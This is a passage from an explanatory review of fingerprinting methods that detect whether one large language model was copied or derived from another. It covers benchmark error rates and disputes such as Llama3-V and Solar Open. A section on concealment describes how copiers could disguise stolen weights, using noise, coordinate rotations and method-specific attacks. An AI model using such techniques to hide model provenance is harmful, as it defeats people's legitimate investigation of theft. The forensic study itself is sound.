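REEF also recognized copies of Llama 2 after the team had removed up to 90 per cent of their weights without retraining them. At 90 per cent, the copies predicted text too badly to be useful.

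The REEF team also tested FuseLLM-7B, whose developers trained Llama 2-7B to match the combined predictions of three models. REEF scored it at 0.9996 against Llama 2, 0.67 against OpenLLaMA and 0.62 against MPT-7B, and the team counted all three as correct identifications. However, OpenLLaMA and MPT contributed predictions but no weights, so FuseLLM is independent of them by Zhu and colleagues' definition. The scores for FuseChat, a second model of this kind, match those of three Sheared-LLaMA models to four decimal places, probably because of a copying error.

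The REEF paper also makes weight comparison look more fragile than it is. It reports a cosine similarity of 0.025 between the weights of Llama 2 and WizardMath-7B, a model fine-tuned on 1.8 billion tokens. Tang and colleagues later measured the same similarity as 0.9996.

### High scores for unrelated models

Tang and colleagues also repeated the REEF test on newer models, again with 200 TruthfulQA questions and layer 18. They used the base and instruction-tuned versions of seven models. The REEF team regard models as unrelated if they score below 0.5, but every unrelated pair scored above that. Unrelated pairs averaged 0.72 and related pairs averaged 0.84, and the two groups' scores overlapped. In a larger test of REEF, all 672 unrelated pairs scored above 0.5.

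Some of this comes from the index. Suppose two models produced completely random vectors of length $d$ for each of $m$ sentences. Each table would have $m$ diagonal entries of about $d$ and roughly $m^2$ other entries of about $\pm\sqrt d$. The diagonals always agree, while the rest cancel out on average, so

$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{md^2}{md^2+m^2d}=\frac{d}{d+m}$$

With 200 sentences and vectors of length 8,192, this comes to 0.976. Tang and colleagues found the same value in a simulation, and a corrected version of CKA reduced it to 0.001. REEF's experiments fit this explanation, since the scores of unrelated models fell as the number of questions rose from 10 to 1,000.

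But the correction only lowered the average similarity between real unrelated models from 0.72 to 0.65. Real activations vary mainly along a few directions, so the bias affects them less than it affects random vectors. Much of the remaining similarity probably comes from training, as the comparison with random weights suggested.

It is still unclear why the REEF team found 0.22 and Tang and colleagues 0.72. The two teams tested different models, and newer ones may have learned from more similar data. Their code may also differ. A third team, which developed a rival method called AttnDiff, found no unrelated model above 0.5 among the 33 it tested with REEF. Until someone explains the difference, a REEF score of 0.7 means little unless it is compared with the scores of similar independent models.

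### Preferences that exist before training

CKA measures what models have learned, so it inevitably picks up similarities in their training. *SeedPrints* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead looks for a trace of the random starting weights. It starts from the observation that an untrained network outputs some tokens more often than others.

The same group later studied this in more detail in *Transformers Are Born Biased* (Li, Tong and colleagues, 2026), giving untrained models 10,000 sequences of random tokens. One model, with the GPT-2 design and 1.2 billion weights, predicted the same token after 10.2 per cent of the longest sequences. If its predictions were spread evenly over its roughly 50,000 tokens, each would come up 0.002 per cent of the time. A second model had the same embeddings but a different seed, and the token it predicted most often was different.

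Li and colleagues trace the preference to two parts of the network. The non-linear function in GPT-2's feed-forward blocks leaves positive numbers almost unchanged but reduces negative ones to nearly zero, so its outputs have a positive average. The next random matrix turns that average into a vector that depends on the seed but hardly at all on the input. Attention then averages over earlier tokens, which cancels many of their differences but keeps what they share. After many layers, the running vectors all point in roughly the same direction, and the model favours the tokens that best match it.

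The effect was much weaker in a small model with the Llama 2 design. The token it predicted most often made up only 0.06 to 0.09 per cent of predictions, and which token that was depended on the length of the sequences. This may be because Llama's gated blocks multiply each unit by a second number that is negative as often as positive, which would bring the average close to zero. Tong and colleagues report that about 20 per cent of the tokens accounted for 80 per cent of the predictions in a Llama-style model. However, 10,000 random choices from Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens would give nearly the same result, so this figure does not show a strong preference.

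SeedPrints therefore doesn't rely on favourite tokens alone. It feeds both models the same sequences of random vectors and finds the output coordinates with the lowest average values in each. For every coordinate on both lists, it checks whether the two models rank the inputs in a similar order, using Kendall's correlation:

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

Here $C$ is the number of pairs of inputs that the models put in the same order, and $D$ is the number they put in opposite orders. Finally, it tests whether these correlations are higher overall than those between two tables of random numbers. The correlations are tiny. In one experiment, those between an untrained model and its trained versions averaged about 0.006 but stayed above chance throughout training.

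The main experiment trained 12-layer Llama-style models from four different seeds on about 10 billion tokens of web text, in the same order. Each trained model matched its own starting weights, with p-values between $4\times10^{-10}$ and 0.003 on last-layer activations. Training on the same text did not make the models match other seeds' starting weights, for which p-values ranged from 0.035 to 0.49.

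Tong and colleagues then tested SeedPrints on public descendants of Llama 2-7B:

| Model | Tokens of further training | SeedPrints p-value | REEF score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-finance-7B | 5 million | $10^{-41}$ | 0.995 |
| Vicuna-1.5-7B | 370 million | $10^{-96}$ | 0.999 |
| WizardMath-7B | 1.8 billion | $4\times10^{-100}$ | 0.998 |
| Meditron-7B | 48 billion | 0.0005 | 0.998 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 500 billion | 0.002 | 0.995 |

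All five pass the cut-off of 0.01, but the evidence for the last two is far weaker. Even if the p-values are accurate, about one independent model in 500 would do as well as CodeLlama by chance. The p-values may also be too small, because the test treats the coordinates as separate observations even though they all come from the same inputs. If the trend continued, SeedPrints might miss a copy trained on several trillion more tokens, whereas AWM still found a clear match after that much training.

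SeedPrints also gives up the main advantage of comparing activations, because it requires both models to accept vectors of the same length, with the coordinates in the same order. A pruned copy with a narrower running vector could not be tested this way.

### Training data mistaken for ancestry

Tong and colleagues argue that earlier fingerprints partly reflect the data a model was trained on. To show this, they took a small base model trained on web text and continued its training on either children's stories or computer code. They did the same with a second model, trained on the same web text but from a different random seed. A good fingerprint should link the first base model to its own two descendants but not to the second model's.

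| Model compared with the base model | SeedPrints p-value | REEF | Standard-deviation curves | Cosine similarity of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descendant, trained on stories | $8\times10^{-89}$ | 0.759 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Independent, trained on stories | 0.90 | 0.658 | 0.950 | 0.332 |
| Descendant, trained on code | $3\times10^{-69}$ | 0.557 | 0.489 | 0.585 |
| Independent, trained on code | 0.83 | 0.580 | 0.445 | 0.301 |

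REEF gave the descendant trained on code a lower score than either independent model, so no cut-off could have sorted the four models correctly. Switching the training data from stories to code lowered the descendant's score by 0.20, while the difference between descendant and independent model was at most 0.10. HonestAGI's standard-deviation curves did no better, giving the base model and an independent one a score of 0.950, higher than the score between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B.

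However, Tong and colleagues overstate their result when they write that all the earlier methods failed on code. They required a score of 0.8 for a match, which is arbitrary for these methods. Any cut-off between 0.34 and 0.58 on the cosine similarity of the weights would have sorted all four models correctly, and so would a lower cut-off on HuRef's products. The experiment is a serious problem for REEF and the standard-deviation curves, but not for direct weight comparison.

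The experiment is also small, with one base model and two kinds of further text. The base model had seen far less text than a commercial one, so the new data could change it more. CodeLlama learned from 500 billion tokens, much of it code, and its REEF similarity to Llama 2 was still 0.995. Tong and colleagues say in the abstract of the 2026 conference version that lineage is much easier to detect after fine-tuning than early in training.

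The REEF paper partly answers the criticism. It shows that Llama 2-7B differs clearly from OpenLLaMA and Amber, which have the Llama architecture but were trained on other data. Architecture therefore can't be the only source of high scores. The comparison can't separate the effect of ancestry from that of training data, because the models differ in both. Tong and colleagues used models that could separate them, trained on the same data from different seeds.

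Work on generated text also suggests that data and random seed leave separate traces. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) trained a classifier to recognize which of several public datasets a passage came from. From text written by a model, the classifier often identified the dataset the model had learned from. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (Suzuki, Ri and Takase, 2025) distinguished models by their text even when their training data was exactly the same, and sometimes when only the random seed differed.

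### Shifts in attention, and gradients

One way to reduce the influence of subject matter is to change a single word in a prompt and measure how the model's attention changes. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 pairs of prompts for *AttnDiff*, on subjects from mathematics to medicine. In one pair, one prompt states that parallel lines "never" intersect and the other that they "always" do. For each attention head, AttnDiff subtracts the attention shares for one prompt from those for the other and keeps the three largest singular values of the difference. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads yields 3,072 numbers per pair. AttnDiff then compares two models with CKA, using the pairs of prompts as REEF uses sentences.

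The subtraction matters most for specialized models. It raised CodeLlama's score against Llama 2 from 0.51 to 0.99, and Llemma's from 0.29 to 0.99. All nine pruned versions of Llama 2-7B in the test scored at least 0.988 with AttnDiff, including Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B at 0.994. In a separate test by Tang and colleagues, AttnDiff scores stayed above 0.98 for three models compressed with GPTQ, a common form of quantization.

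AttnDiff's scores for unrelated models are less reassuring. They stay below 0.22 in an example in the paper's abstract. But with a cut-off of 0.25, AttnDiff found all 36 related models at a precision of 82 per cent, which means that 8 of the 33 unrelated models also scored at least 0.25. Tang and colleagues wrote their own prompt pairs and got an average of 0.75 for unrelated models. The bias described above may partly explain the high scores, because AttnDiff uses the uncorrected version of CKA with only 60 pairs and thousands of numbers for each. Its developers also found that unrelated models scored high when they used 15 pairs or fewer.

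Other researchers compare gradients, which describe how a model's loss would change if its weights or inputs changed slightly. In a 2025 paper cited by *TokenPrint* (2026), Wu, Zhao and Wang present TensorGuard, which summarizes how a model's gradients respond to random changes in the input. Tong and colleagues tested a gradient-based method on a public benchmark, and it did rather poorly, with an AUC of 0.78 overall and 0.70 on quantized models. Gradients may be more sensitive to quantization than activations are.

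### The path through the layers

Tang and colleagues suspected that two models might arrive at similar activations in different ways. Their method, TrFP, therefore measures how the running vector changes from layer to layer. If $h^{(l)}$ is the vector before layer $l$, TrFP records three numbers for each prompt:

$$\rho^{(l)}=\frac{\|h^{(l+1)}-h^{(l)}\|}{\|h^{(l)}\|},\qquad \delta^{(l)}=\rho^{(l)}-\rho^{(l-1)},\qquad e^{(l)}=\|h^{(l+1)}-h^{(0)}\|$$

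Here $\rho$ is the size of a layer's change relative to the length of the vector it received, $\delta$ is the difference between this ratio and the previous layer's, and $e$ is the distance from the starting vector. Suppose the vector starts at (3, 4) and the first layer moves it to (6, 8). Its length was 5 and it moved by 5, so $\rho=1$ and $e=5$. If the second layer moves it to (6, 3), then $\rho=0.5$, $\delta=-0.5$ and $e=3.16$. The distance $e$ falls because the second layer partly reverses the first layer's change. Shuffling or rotating the coordinates changes none of these lengths.

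TrFP then subtracts the average over all prompts at each layer and divides by the overall spread. This removes the shared trends that HonestAGI's curves left in, leaving the differences in how the model treats each prompt. The final score is the cosine similarity between the two models' triples, averaged over 200 prompts and all layers. If one model has more layers, TrFP matches layers by relative depth.

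With a cut-off of 0.5, TrFP sorted all 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs correctly. Related pairs averaged 0.89 and unrelated ones 0.25. CodeLlama and Llemma both scored above 0.999 against Llama 2. The three quantized models averaged 0.88 and six pruned ones averaged 0.91, but one of the pruned scores looks wrong. Sheared-LLaMA-2.7B scored 0.91 against Llama 2, while a version of it fine-tuned on conversations scored 0.9996, and fine-tuning should not bring a pruned model that much closer to Llama 2. REEF's score for the fine-tuned version jumps in the same way in both papers, so the published file may not be the model its name suggests. Without that version, the pruned models average 0.89, still far above the cut-off.

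The 672 unrelated pairs are weaker evidence than they seem, because they all come from seven model families. The most useful pair is Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, which Alibaba trained separately but presumably on much the same text. Their CKA of 0.80 was the highest of any unrelated pair of base models, but their TrFP score was below 0.5. This suggests that shared training data is less likely to cause a false match with TrFP than with REEF. However, the two models also differ in size, and Tang and colleagues did not test TrFP on models that differ only in their random seed.

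## How often the methods err, and how they stand up to concealment

Most scores so far come from teams that tested their own method on models they chose. Shao and colleagues built a public benchmark, LeaFBench, to test different methods on the same models.

### What LeaFBench contains

LeaFBench covers seven base models with 1.1 to 14 billion weights: Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama 3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-2B, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama 2-7B. Shao and colleagues count 149 "model instances" in these seven families:

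| Kind of instance | Number |
|---|---|
| Original base models (TinyLlama appears only in its chat version) | 6 |
| Instruction-tuned versions | 7 |
| Other fine-tuned models | 18 |
| Models fine-tuned through a small set of added weights | 9 |
| Quantized models | 9 |
| Merged models | 9 |
| Models trained on a teacher's answers | 7 |
| Same weights, different system prompt | 42 |
| Same weights, different sampling settings | 21 |
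| Same weights, with retrieved documents added to the question | 7 |
| Same weights, with reworded questions or noisy output | 14 |

Only the 65 instances in the first seven rows have different weights. The other 84 are the seven instruction-tuned models again, running under other conditions. They make the test harder for methods that analyze answers, but for methods that analyze weights, they are exact copies.

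There are 13 possible originals, six base models and seven instruction-tuned models. Comparing each of them with all 149 instances would give 1,937 pairs, of which about 14 per cent are related. A method that labelled every pair "unrelated" would therefore be right about 86 per cent of the time, so accuracy is a poor measure here. Shao and colleagues also report the AUC and the share of related pairs a method finds when its cut-off wrongly flags no more than 1 per cent of unrelated ones. They also use the Mahalanobis distance, which is the gap between the scores of related and unrelated pairs relative to how widely the scores spread.

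### Scores for methods that use the weights

Zhang and Goldstein later ran MDIR on LeaFBench and listed its results beside those Shao and colleagues obtained for four other white-box methods. "Gradient" is Shao and colleagues' adaptation of TensorGuard.

| Method | Accuracy | AUC | Related pairs found at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.812 | 0.798 | 0.374 |
| REEF | 0.892 | 0.896 | 0.634 |
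| HuRef | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.943 |
| Standard-deviation curves | 0.996 | 0.995 | 0.992 |
| MDIR | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The perfect scores come from MDIR's own developers. They are only slightly better than those of two much simpler methods, since an accuracy of 0.996 means about eight errors in 1,937 pairs. HuRef and the standard-deviation curves both had an AUC of 1.000 for twelve of the thirteen originals; for TinyLlama, they had 0.937 and 0.877 respectively. In the SELF paper, Zhang and colleagues identify a likely cause, a merged model called dot-v2.7 that contains very little of TinyLlama. SELF and the other methods in their comparison all failed to recognize it.

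Zhang and colleagues also tested SELF, HuRef and REEF on only the 65 different sets of weights, without exact copies. HuRef found 88.8 per cent of related pairs at a 1 per cent false positive rate, down from 94.3 per cent on the full benchmark. Both figures correspond to roughly 15 missed pairs, so the exact copies probably raised the full-benchmark figure by adding related pairs without adding misses. SELF found 97.9 per cent, though its own developers again ran the test.

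REEF's accuracy of 0.892 is barely better than always answering "unrelated", and the gradient method's is worse. REEF's lowest AUC, 0.750, came when the original was Llama 2-7B, the model on which REEF's developers had reported almost perfect separation. This adds to the doubts that Tang and colleagues raised about REEF's cut-off.

The high AUC of the standard-deviation curves is compatible with the finding by Chen and colleagues that unrelated models often score above 0.9 on them. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, and the fine-tuned models in that study all scored higher than the unrelated ones. Even when a method ranks such pairs perfectly, a score of 0.927, like the one for Pangu and Qwen, can be almost no evidence of whether two models are related. The Mahalanobis distance may reflect this problem, since it is 1.741 for the standard-deviation curves and 2.091 for REEF,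 even though REEF ranks the pairs much less accurately.

HuRef's perfect AUC for Qwen2.5-7B on LeaFBench is harder to explain. The benchmark includes the Qwen2.5-Math and Qwen2.5-Coder series, which the AWM team found HuRef could not tell from models unrelated to Qwen2.5-7B. Shao and colleagues had to adapt HuRef to newer attention designs by duplicating some of the key and value matrices, and the AWM team may have done this differently. Until someone compares the two versions, it is unclear whether HuRef still works after trillions of tokens of further training.

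### Scores for methods that use only the answers

Black-box methods do far worse. Shao and colleagues tested four of them, and two teams have since tried to improve on the results. *Reading Between the Lines* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced ZeroPrint, which estimates how a model's answers change when a few words of the question change. *SetPrint* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) compared such changes in a different way, and also tested LLM DNA, which must be trained on labelled examples.

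| Method | AUC | Related pairs found at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| SEF | 0.581 | 0.282 |
| LLMmap | 0.632 | 0.253 |
| MET | 0.654 | 0.356 |
| TRAP | 0.712 | 0.227 |
| ZeroPrint | 0.720 | 0.366 |
| SetPrint | 0.776 | 0.403 |
| LLM DNA with a trained classifier | 0.806 | 0.292 |

Even SetPrint, published in November 2026, misses about 60 per cent of related pairs at a false positive rate of 1 per cent. LLM DNA has the highest AUC but finds fewer related pairs than SetPrint at that rate, so it would be less useful to someone who wants to avoid false accusations. TRAP and MET differ in the same way.

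More queries help somewhat. SetPrint and ZeroPrint each used 200 queries per model. ZeroPrint's AUC rose from 0.720 to 0.778 with more variations of each question, which took 600 queries.

The black-box methods are also much worse at recognizing descendants of a base model than those of an instruction-tuned one. TRAP's AUC ranged from 0.50 to 0.71 for the base models and from 0.78 to 0.89 for the instruction-tuned ones. Shao and colleagues suggest this is because instruction-tuned models answer more predictably. The benchmark's make-up probably contributes too, because more than half of the instances related to each instruction-tuned model are that same model with different settings.

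### Many variants, few independent models

All these scores depend on a small number of independent models. Seven base models form only 21 pairs. If a method wrongly links Llama 2 with Mistral, it will probably link many of their fine-tuned versions too, so the more than 1,600 unrelated pairs in LeaFBench are far from independent trials. If we count only the 21 base-model pairs, a method with a true false positive rate of 13 per cent would still get them all right about one time in twenty.

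Adding more variants does not solve this. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2026) reports almost no false positives in a test with about 700 variants, but those variants descend from five base models. Other tests are small overall. For example, *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* compares its method with REEF and HuRef on 29 pairs.

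The related pairs in LeaFBench are also mostly easy. Many are quantized copies or models fine-tuned briefly for a particular task. Only three stand out for very long further training, all from the Qwen2.5-Math and Qwen2.5-Coder series. Zhang and Goldstein point out that the benchmark contains no pruned or enlarged models. They therefore compared another 25 models, including pruned and upcycled ones, and report that MDIR identified every known relationship among them.

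LeaFBench also has no unrelated pairs that test whether a method mistakes a student for a descendant of its teacher. Each of its seven distilled models started from the weights of the base model it is listed under. DeepSeek made one of them by training Qwen2.5-14B on answers from its own R1 model, and the benchmark correctly counts it as a descendant of Qwen. Thakur and Khoury set a harder test in two controlled experiments with very small networks, where nine of the 46 unrelated pairs consist of a teacher and a student that inherited none of its weights. They also compared Llama 2-7B with seven independent models of the same architecture, so a method could not tell them apart by architecture, as it could with most unrelated pairs in LeaFBench.

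Bin Adil and Aamir chose labels more carefully for LineageBench, the benchmark they built to test modelDNA. They accepted a model's ancestry only if the organization that published the model had documented it, because modelDNA is meant to check the less reliable tags on Hugging Face. The modelDNA results given earlier, for 13 derived models, eight possible parents and 107 unrelated pairs, come from this benchmark.

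modelDNA made no errors on these pairs. It reports a match at a probability of 0.90 or more and treats anything between 0.50 and 0.90 as inconclusive. However, Bin Adil and Aamir had excluded two difficult suspects from the score because they expected modelDNA to abstain on them: SOLAR-10.7B, the expanded model it failed to match, and a heavily quantized model. They also left out wrong parents from the same family as the suspect, since some of those really do share weights. As a result, LineageBench does not test whether modelDNA can distinguish separately trained models within a family.

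Bin Adil and Aamir say the result should be read as "no errors at this scale". Even if the 107 pairs were independent, a method with a false positive rate of nearly 3 per cent would produce no errors about one time in twenty. The pairs reuse the same eight parents, so the uncertainty is greater.

The choice of cut-off can make a method look even better. Researchers who report the share of related pairs detected at 1 per cent false positives set the cut-off after seeing how the benchmark's unrelated pairs scored. An investigator with a new pair has to reuse that cut-off, which may no longer hold false positives to 1 per cent. GhostSpec's published accuracy has the same weakness. Zhang and Goldstein instead derived MDIR's cut-off from theory, and found that any p-value cut-off from 0.001 down to $10^{-125{,}105}$ would have given the same verdicts on LeaFBench. modelDNA's probabilities come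 from artificial pairs of models rather than from LineageBench, though its developers warn that the exact values are less reliable than the rankings.

### What a 1 per cent error rate means in practice

The number of false positives depends on how many unrelated pairs an investigator checks. With a false positive rate of 1 per cent, a method would wrongly flag ten out of one thousand unrelated pairs on average.

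Suppose the same search also includes ten related pairs. With HuRef's score on LeaFBench, the investigator would find about nine of them, and roughly half of the 19 flagged pairs would be false alarms. With SetPrint's score, the investigator would find about four, and ten of the 14 flagged pairs would be false alarms.

The problem arises even with a single suspect. modelDNA compares each model with a database of 37 base models. If every comparison had a separate 1 per cent chance of a false match, a model that its developer had trained from scratch would match at least one of the 37 about 31 per cent of the time:

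$$1-0.99^{37}\approx0.31$$

modelDNA's true rate may well be much lower, but a benchmark with 107 unrelated pairs cannot establish that. A broad search therefore needs either a far stricter cut-off or a second, different test of every match. A match is more convincing if there was already a good reason to suspect that particular pair, such as a copied mistake or an unusual shared vocabulary.

Bin Adil and Aamir regard a false accusation as the worst error their tool can make, and accept more missed copies to avoid it. This seems right for a public tool, since a wrongly accused developer may struggle to prove that a model is original. Someone who only wants to decide which models to examine more closely could reasonably use a lower cut-off.

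### Concealment

The benchmarks barely test whether the methods can catch copiers who try to hide what they have done. LeaFBench's reworded questions and noisy outputs affect only the black-box methods, and according to Zhang and Goldstein, none of LeaFBench's models has rearranged attention weights. The near-perfect white-box scores therefore apply to models altered for ordinary reasons, with no attempt at disguise.

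Zhang and Goldstein tested one simple disguise, adding random noise to a model's embeddings. They measured the noise relative to the typical size of the original numbers, so a level of 1 means the noise is as large as the embeddings. The table gives the results for Llama 3.2-3B. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25 per cent.

| Noise level | MDIR score, % of maximum | Cosine similarity | CKA (REEF) | MMLU, % correct |
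|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 1 | 54.1 |
| 0.1 | 99.99 | 0.995 | 0.999 | 53.7 |
| 0.3 | 99.9 | 0.958 | 0.985 | 51.3 |
| 1 | 99.2 | 0.707 | 0.721 | 26.0 |
| 3 | 93.1 | 0.316 | 0.455 | 24.9 |

At a noise level of 1, the model can only guess, but MDIR still gives it 99.2 per cent of the maximum score. The smaller Qwen3-0.6B-Base similarly scored 99.8 per cent on MDIR and 27.1 per cent on MMLU. MDIR tolerates so much noise because it sums products over the whole vocabulary, so random errors in tens of thousands of rows largely cancel out.

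Zhang and Goldstein conclude that MDIR is more robust than HuRef and REEF. For HuRef, the test doesn't really show this. The comparison uses plain cosine similarity, which falls with a noise level of $t$ in a predictable way:

$$\cos\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+t^2}}$$

At the highest noise level this is still 0.316, whereas unrelated vectors of this size would score close to 0. CKA falls into the range that Tang and colleagues found for unrelated models only once the model has become useless. While the model still works reasonably well, all three measures show an obvious match. The experiment shows that random noise is a bad way to hide a copy, but it hardly helps to choose between the methods.

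The methods also withstand random damage much better than a disguise designed to defeat them. The rotations described earlier reduce cosine similarity to zero without changing the model's answers, so a copier can sometimes disguise a model without making it perform worse. Attackers who adapt to a particular method have already defeated many published schemes, including, as Bin Adil and Aamir note, some that researchers had believed robust. Zhang and Goldstein acknowledge that some combinations of changes might evade MDIR too.

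Trying to disguise a copied model may itself leave evidence. If two models' singular values match but their weights do not, modelDNA reports the mismatch as suspicious. Using several measurements also means that a copier has to defeat all of them. But Bin Adil and Aamir do not claim that modelDNA could catch someone who retrains a model extensively to hide its origin.

The claim that "continued training is not enough" is therefore well supported only when the investigator has both sets of weights and the copier has done nothing but train the model further, at least up to the few trillion tokens that researchers have tested. If the investigator can see only the answers, ordinary fine-tuning may well be enough to hide a copy, since the best method in these tests misses most related pairs at a tolerable error rate. If the copier deliberately disguises the weights, a fingerprint's survival of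 ordinary training is little evidence that it will survive the disguise. Most of the evidence comes from models whose developers published them openly and named the original, whereas the title of Yoon and colleagues' paper refers to stealing a model, which suggests someone with a motive to hide the theft.

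## What weight forensics has found in other released models

Benchmarks use models whose ancestry nobody disputes. In a real dispute, an investigator usually has a suspicion and two sets of published files, and may feel pressure to publish quickly. In several disputes, the developer later admitted the reuse or the accuser withdrew the claim, so we can check how good the evidence was.

### Llama3-V and the bamboo slips

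Llama3-V, the copied model mentioned at the start, answers questions about images. A small team that included two Stanford students released it in May 2024 and said it had cost less than $500 to train. Users soon noticed that its files resembled those of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, which researchers at Tsinghua University and the start-up ModelBest had published shortly before. After someone renamed the variables, Llama3-V's weights ran in MiniCPM's program. This showed that the two models had the same architecture, but the team could have copied the program and still trained their own weights.

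The MiniCPM team had better evidence. They had taught their model to read the characters on Tsinghua's collection of bamboo slips, which are more than 2,000 years old, using images they had scanned and labelled themselves and had not published. Llama3-V could read the characters too. The team reported on GitHub that the two models gave the same answer for 87 per cent of 1,000 test images. As a control, they tested other image models built on Llama 3, which had no answers in common.

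The two models also made many of the same mistakes. Two models that can both read a character will agree on the right answer, but thousands of wrong answers are possible, so shared mistakes are much harder to explain by chance. The students could in principle have produced the same mistakes by training their model on MiniCPM's answers, but they would have needed pictures of the slips to ask it about.

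The MiniCPM team also found that adding random noise to their own weights produced a model that behaved almost exactly like Llama3-V. If the noise was meant to disguise the copying, later experiments by Zhang and Goldstein suggest it was a poor method. In early June, two of Llama3-V's three developers apologized to the MiniCPM team and withdrew the model, saying that the third had written the code. No independent body investigated, but the apology and the bamboo characters leave little doubt that the model was copied.

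### Normalization weights in Solar Open

A similar accusation in South Korea was discredited within days. The government was supporting several companies in building national AI models and expected them to train the models from scratch. In January 2026 the head of Sionic AI, a Korean start-up, claimed that one of the models, Upstage's Solar Open 100B, was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, made by the Chinese company Zhipu. The main evidence was a cosine similarity close to 1 between the two models' normalization weights.

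For most matrices, such a high value would be very strong evidence. But normalization weights usually start at 1 and stay positive, so any two sets of them point in roughly the same direction. Suppose two unrelated models each have $n$ such weights with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$. The deviations from the mean cancel out when we multiply the two sets together, which leaves a sum of about $n\mu^2$. Each vector's squared length is $n(\mu^2+s^2)$, so

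$$\cos\approx\frac{\mu^2}{\mu^2+s^2}$$

If the standard deviation is a tenth of the mean, the cosine similarity is 0.99 even for unrelated models. If the standard deviation is three tenths of the mean, the similarity is still 0.92.

Subtracting the mean from each set before comparing them, which turns the cosine similarity into a correlation, fixes this. For example, the weights (0.9, 1.1, 1.0, 1.0) and (1.1, 1.0, 0.9, 1.0) have a cosine similarity of 0.99 but a correlation of −0.5. Each normalization weight belongs to one coordinate of the running vector, and there is no reason for the same coordinates to have large weights in unrelated models. With 4,096 coordinates, the correlation between two such models' weights should typically be within about 0.02 of zero.

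Upstage replied that unrelated models also have similar normalization weights, and that these weights make up only a tiny fraction of a model. Other developers then added a missing control, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE, which nobody suspected of being a copy. It scored about as high as the supposed copy, and most of the similarity disappeared once they subtracted the mean. Upstage also showed its training logs and checkpoints at a public session. The head of Sionic AI apologized for publishing the claim without checking it thoroughly enough.

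HonestAGI's standard-deviation curves lacked the same control. In both cases, repeating the calculation was easy but would only have produced the same misleading number. Upstage quickly disproved the accusation against it because it had kept its training records and was willing to show them.

### Reuse that developers confirmed

Another model in the Korean programme did contain someone else's weights. Naver's HyperCLOVA X SEED 32B Think has a vision encoder, which turns images into vectors, and critics compared it with the one in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. The cosine similarity was above 0.99, as in the Solar Open case, but this time the correlation was also about 0.99. Naver confirmed that it had used an outside encoder and said it had developed the language model itself. The government dropped Naver from the programme later that month, partly because of the encoder.

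The encoder was public, so the argument was about whether the model counted as Naver's own work rather than about theft. The case also shows why an investigator should compare models part by part. The encoder is small compared with the language model, so an average over all the weights might have hidden the match.

In March 2026 the coding company Cursor released a model called Composer 2 without naming its base model. A user noticed a reference to Kimi in the model's internal name, and Cursor confirmed that Composer 2 started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Nobody could have found this by comparing weights, because Cursor had not published them.

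### How starting weights reveal a seed and a chip

All these investigations compared one model with another. In November 2026 Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, instead compared models with the random numbers their developers had used as starting weights. The results appeared in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. DePue wanted to know which chips Chinese companies were using, but his study also provides some of the most direct evidence that starting weights survive commercial training.

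Computers generate "random" starting weights with a fixed procedure, so PyTorch, the software many developers use, produces the same numbers every time it is given the same seed and settings. In a PyTorch forum thread, *Load Pytorch weights and see what seed it was trained on*, someone replied that the seed couldn't be recovered from a model's weights, and that even someone who knew the seed would need the same setup, because different hardware might generate different numbers. DePue used such differences to identify the hardware.

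A graphics chip fills a large matrix by dividing the work among many parallel threads. *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* (Owen, 2026) compares the threads to writers who each have a fixed list of numbers and take turns filling a row of boxes. Suppose thread A's list is A1, A2, A3 and so on, and the other threads have similar lists. A chip with five threads and a chip with four would fill the first ten positions as follows.

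| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Five threads** | A1 | B1 | C1 | D1 | E1 | A2 | B2 | C2 | D2 | E2 |
| **Four threads** | A1 | B1 | C1 | D1 | A2 | B2 | C2 | D2 | A3 | B3 |

The two rows agree only in the first four positions. Real chips use 2,048 threads per processor core when they fill a large matrix. Nvidia's older Hopper chips (the H100 SXM, H200 and H800) have 132 cores and therefore use 270,336 threads. Its newer Blackwell chips have 148 cores (B200 and B300) or 152 (GB200 and GB300), so they use 303,104 or 311,296 threads.

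In this simple scheme, a Hopper chip and a Blackwell chip with the same seed would produce the same values only for the first 270,336 weights, or about 0.05 per cent of a matrix of 500 million. A search with the right seed and the wrong chip will therefore fail almost as badly as one with the wrong seed. A matrix with fewer weights than threads can't be used to identify the chip, because every chip fills it in the same way.

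Training changes most of these numbers. According to Owen, some weights keep their starting values almost exactly, such as those reserved for words that never appeared in the training data. The others keep only a weak statistical relation to their starting values. DePue tried different seeds and thread counts and chose the combination that best reproduced the pattern that survived training. DePue then tested that combination, unchanged, on weights not used in the search.

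A weak relation can still be strong evidence if there are enough weights. The correlation between two unrelated sets of $n$ numbers has a standard deviation, or sigma, of about $1/\sqrt n$, so a correlation of $r$ is

$$z=r\sqrt n$$

sigma from zero. With 25 million weights, a correlation of just 0.01 is 50 sigma.

DePue searched about 6 trillion combinations, so some will match fairly well by chance. The best of $N$ chance results should reach at most about $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ sigma, which is 7.7 for 6 trillion, and Unemployment Labs puts the figure at about 8. The strongest match for each of the six models that fitted Blackwell was between 49 and 1,385 sigma, and the weakest individual test Unemployment Labs reports was 20 sigma. So, as with MDIR, coincidence is no longer the main worry.

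### Six models that match Blackwell

The United States requires a licence to export Blackwell chips to China, and Unemployment Labs knew of none that had been reported. Four Chinese companies nevertheless seem to have switched from Hopper to Blackwell:

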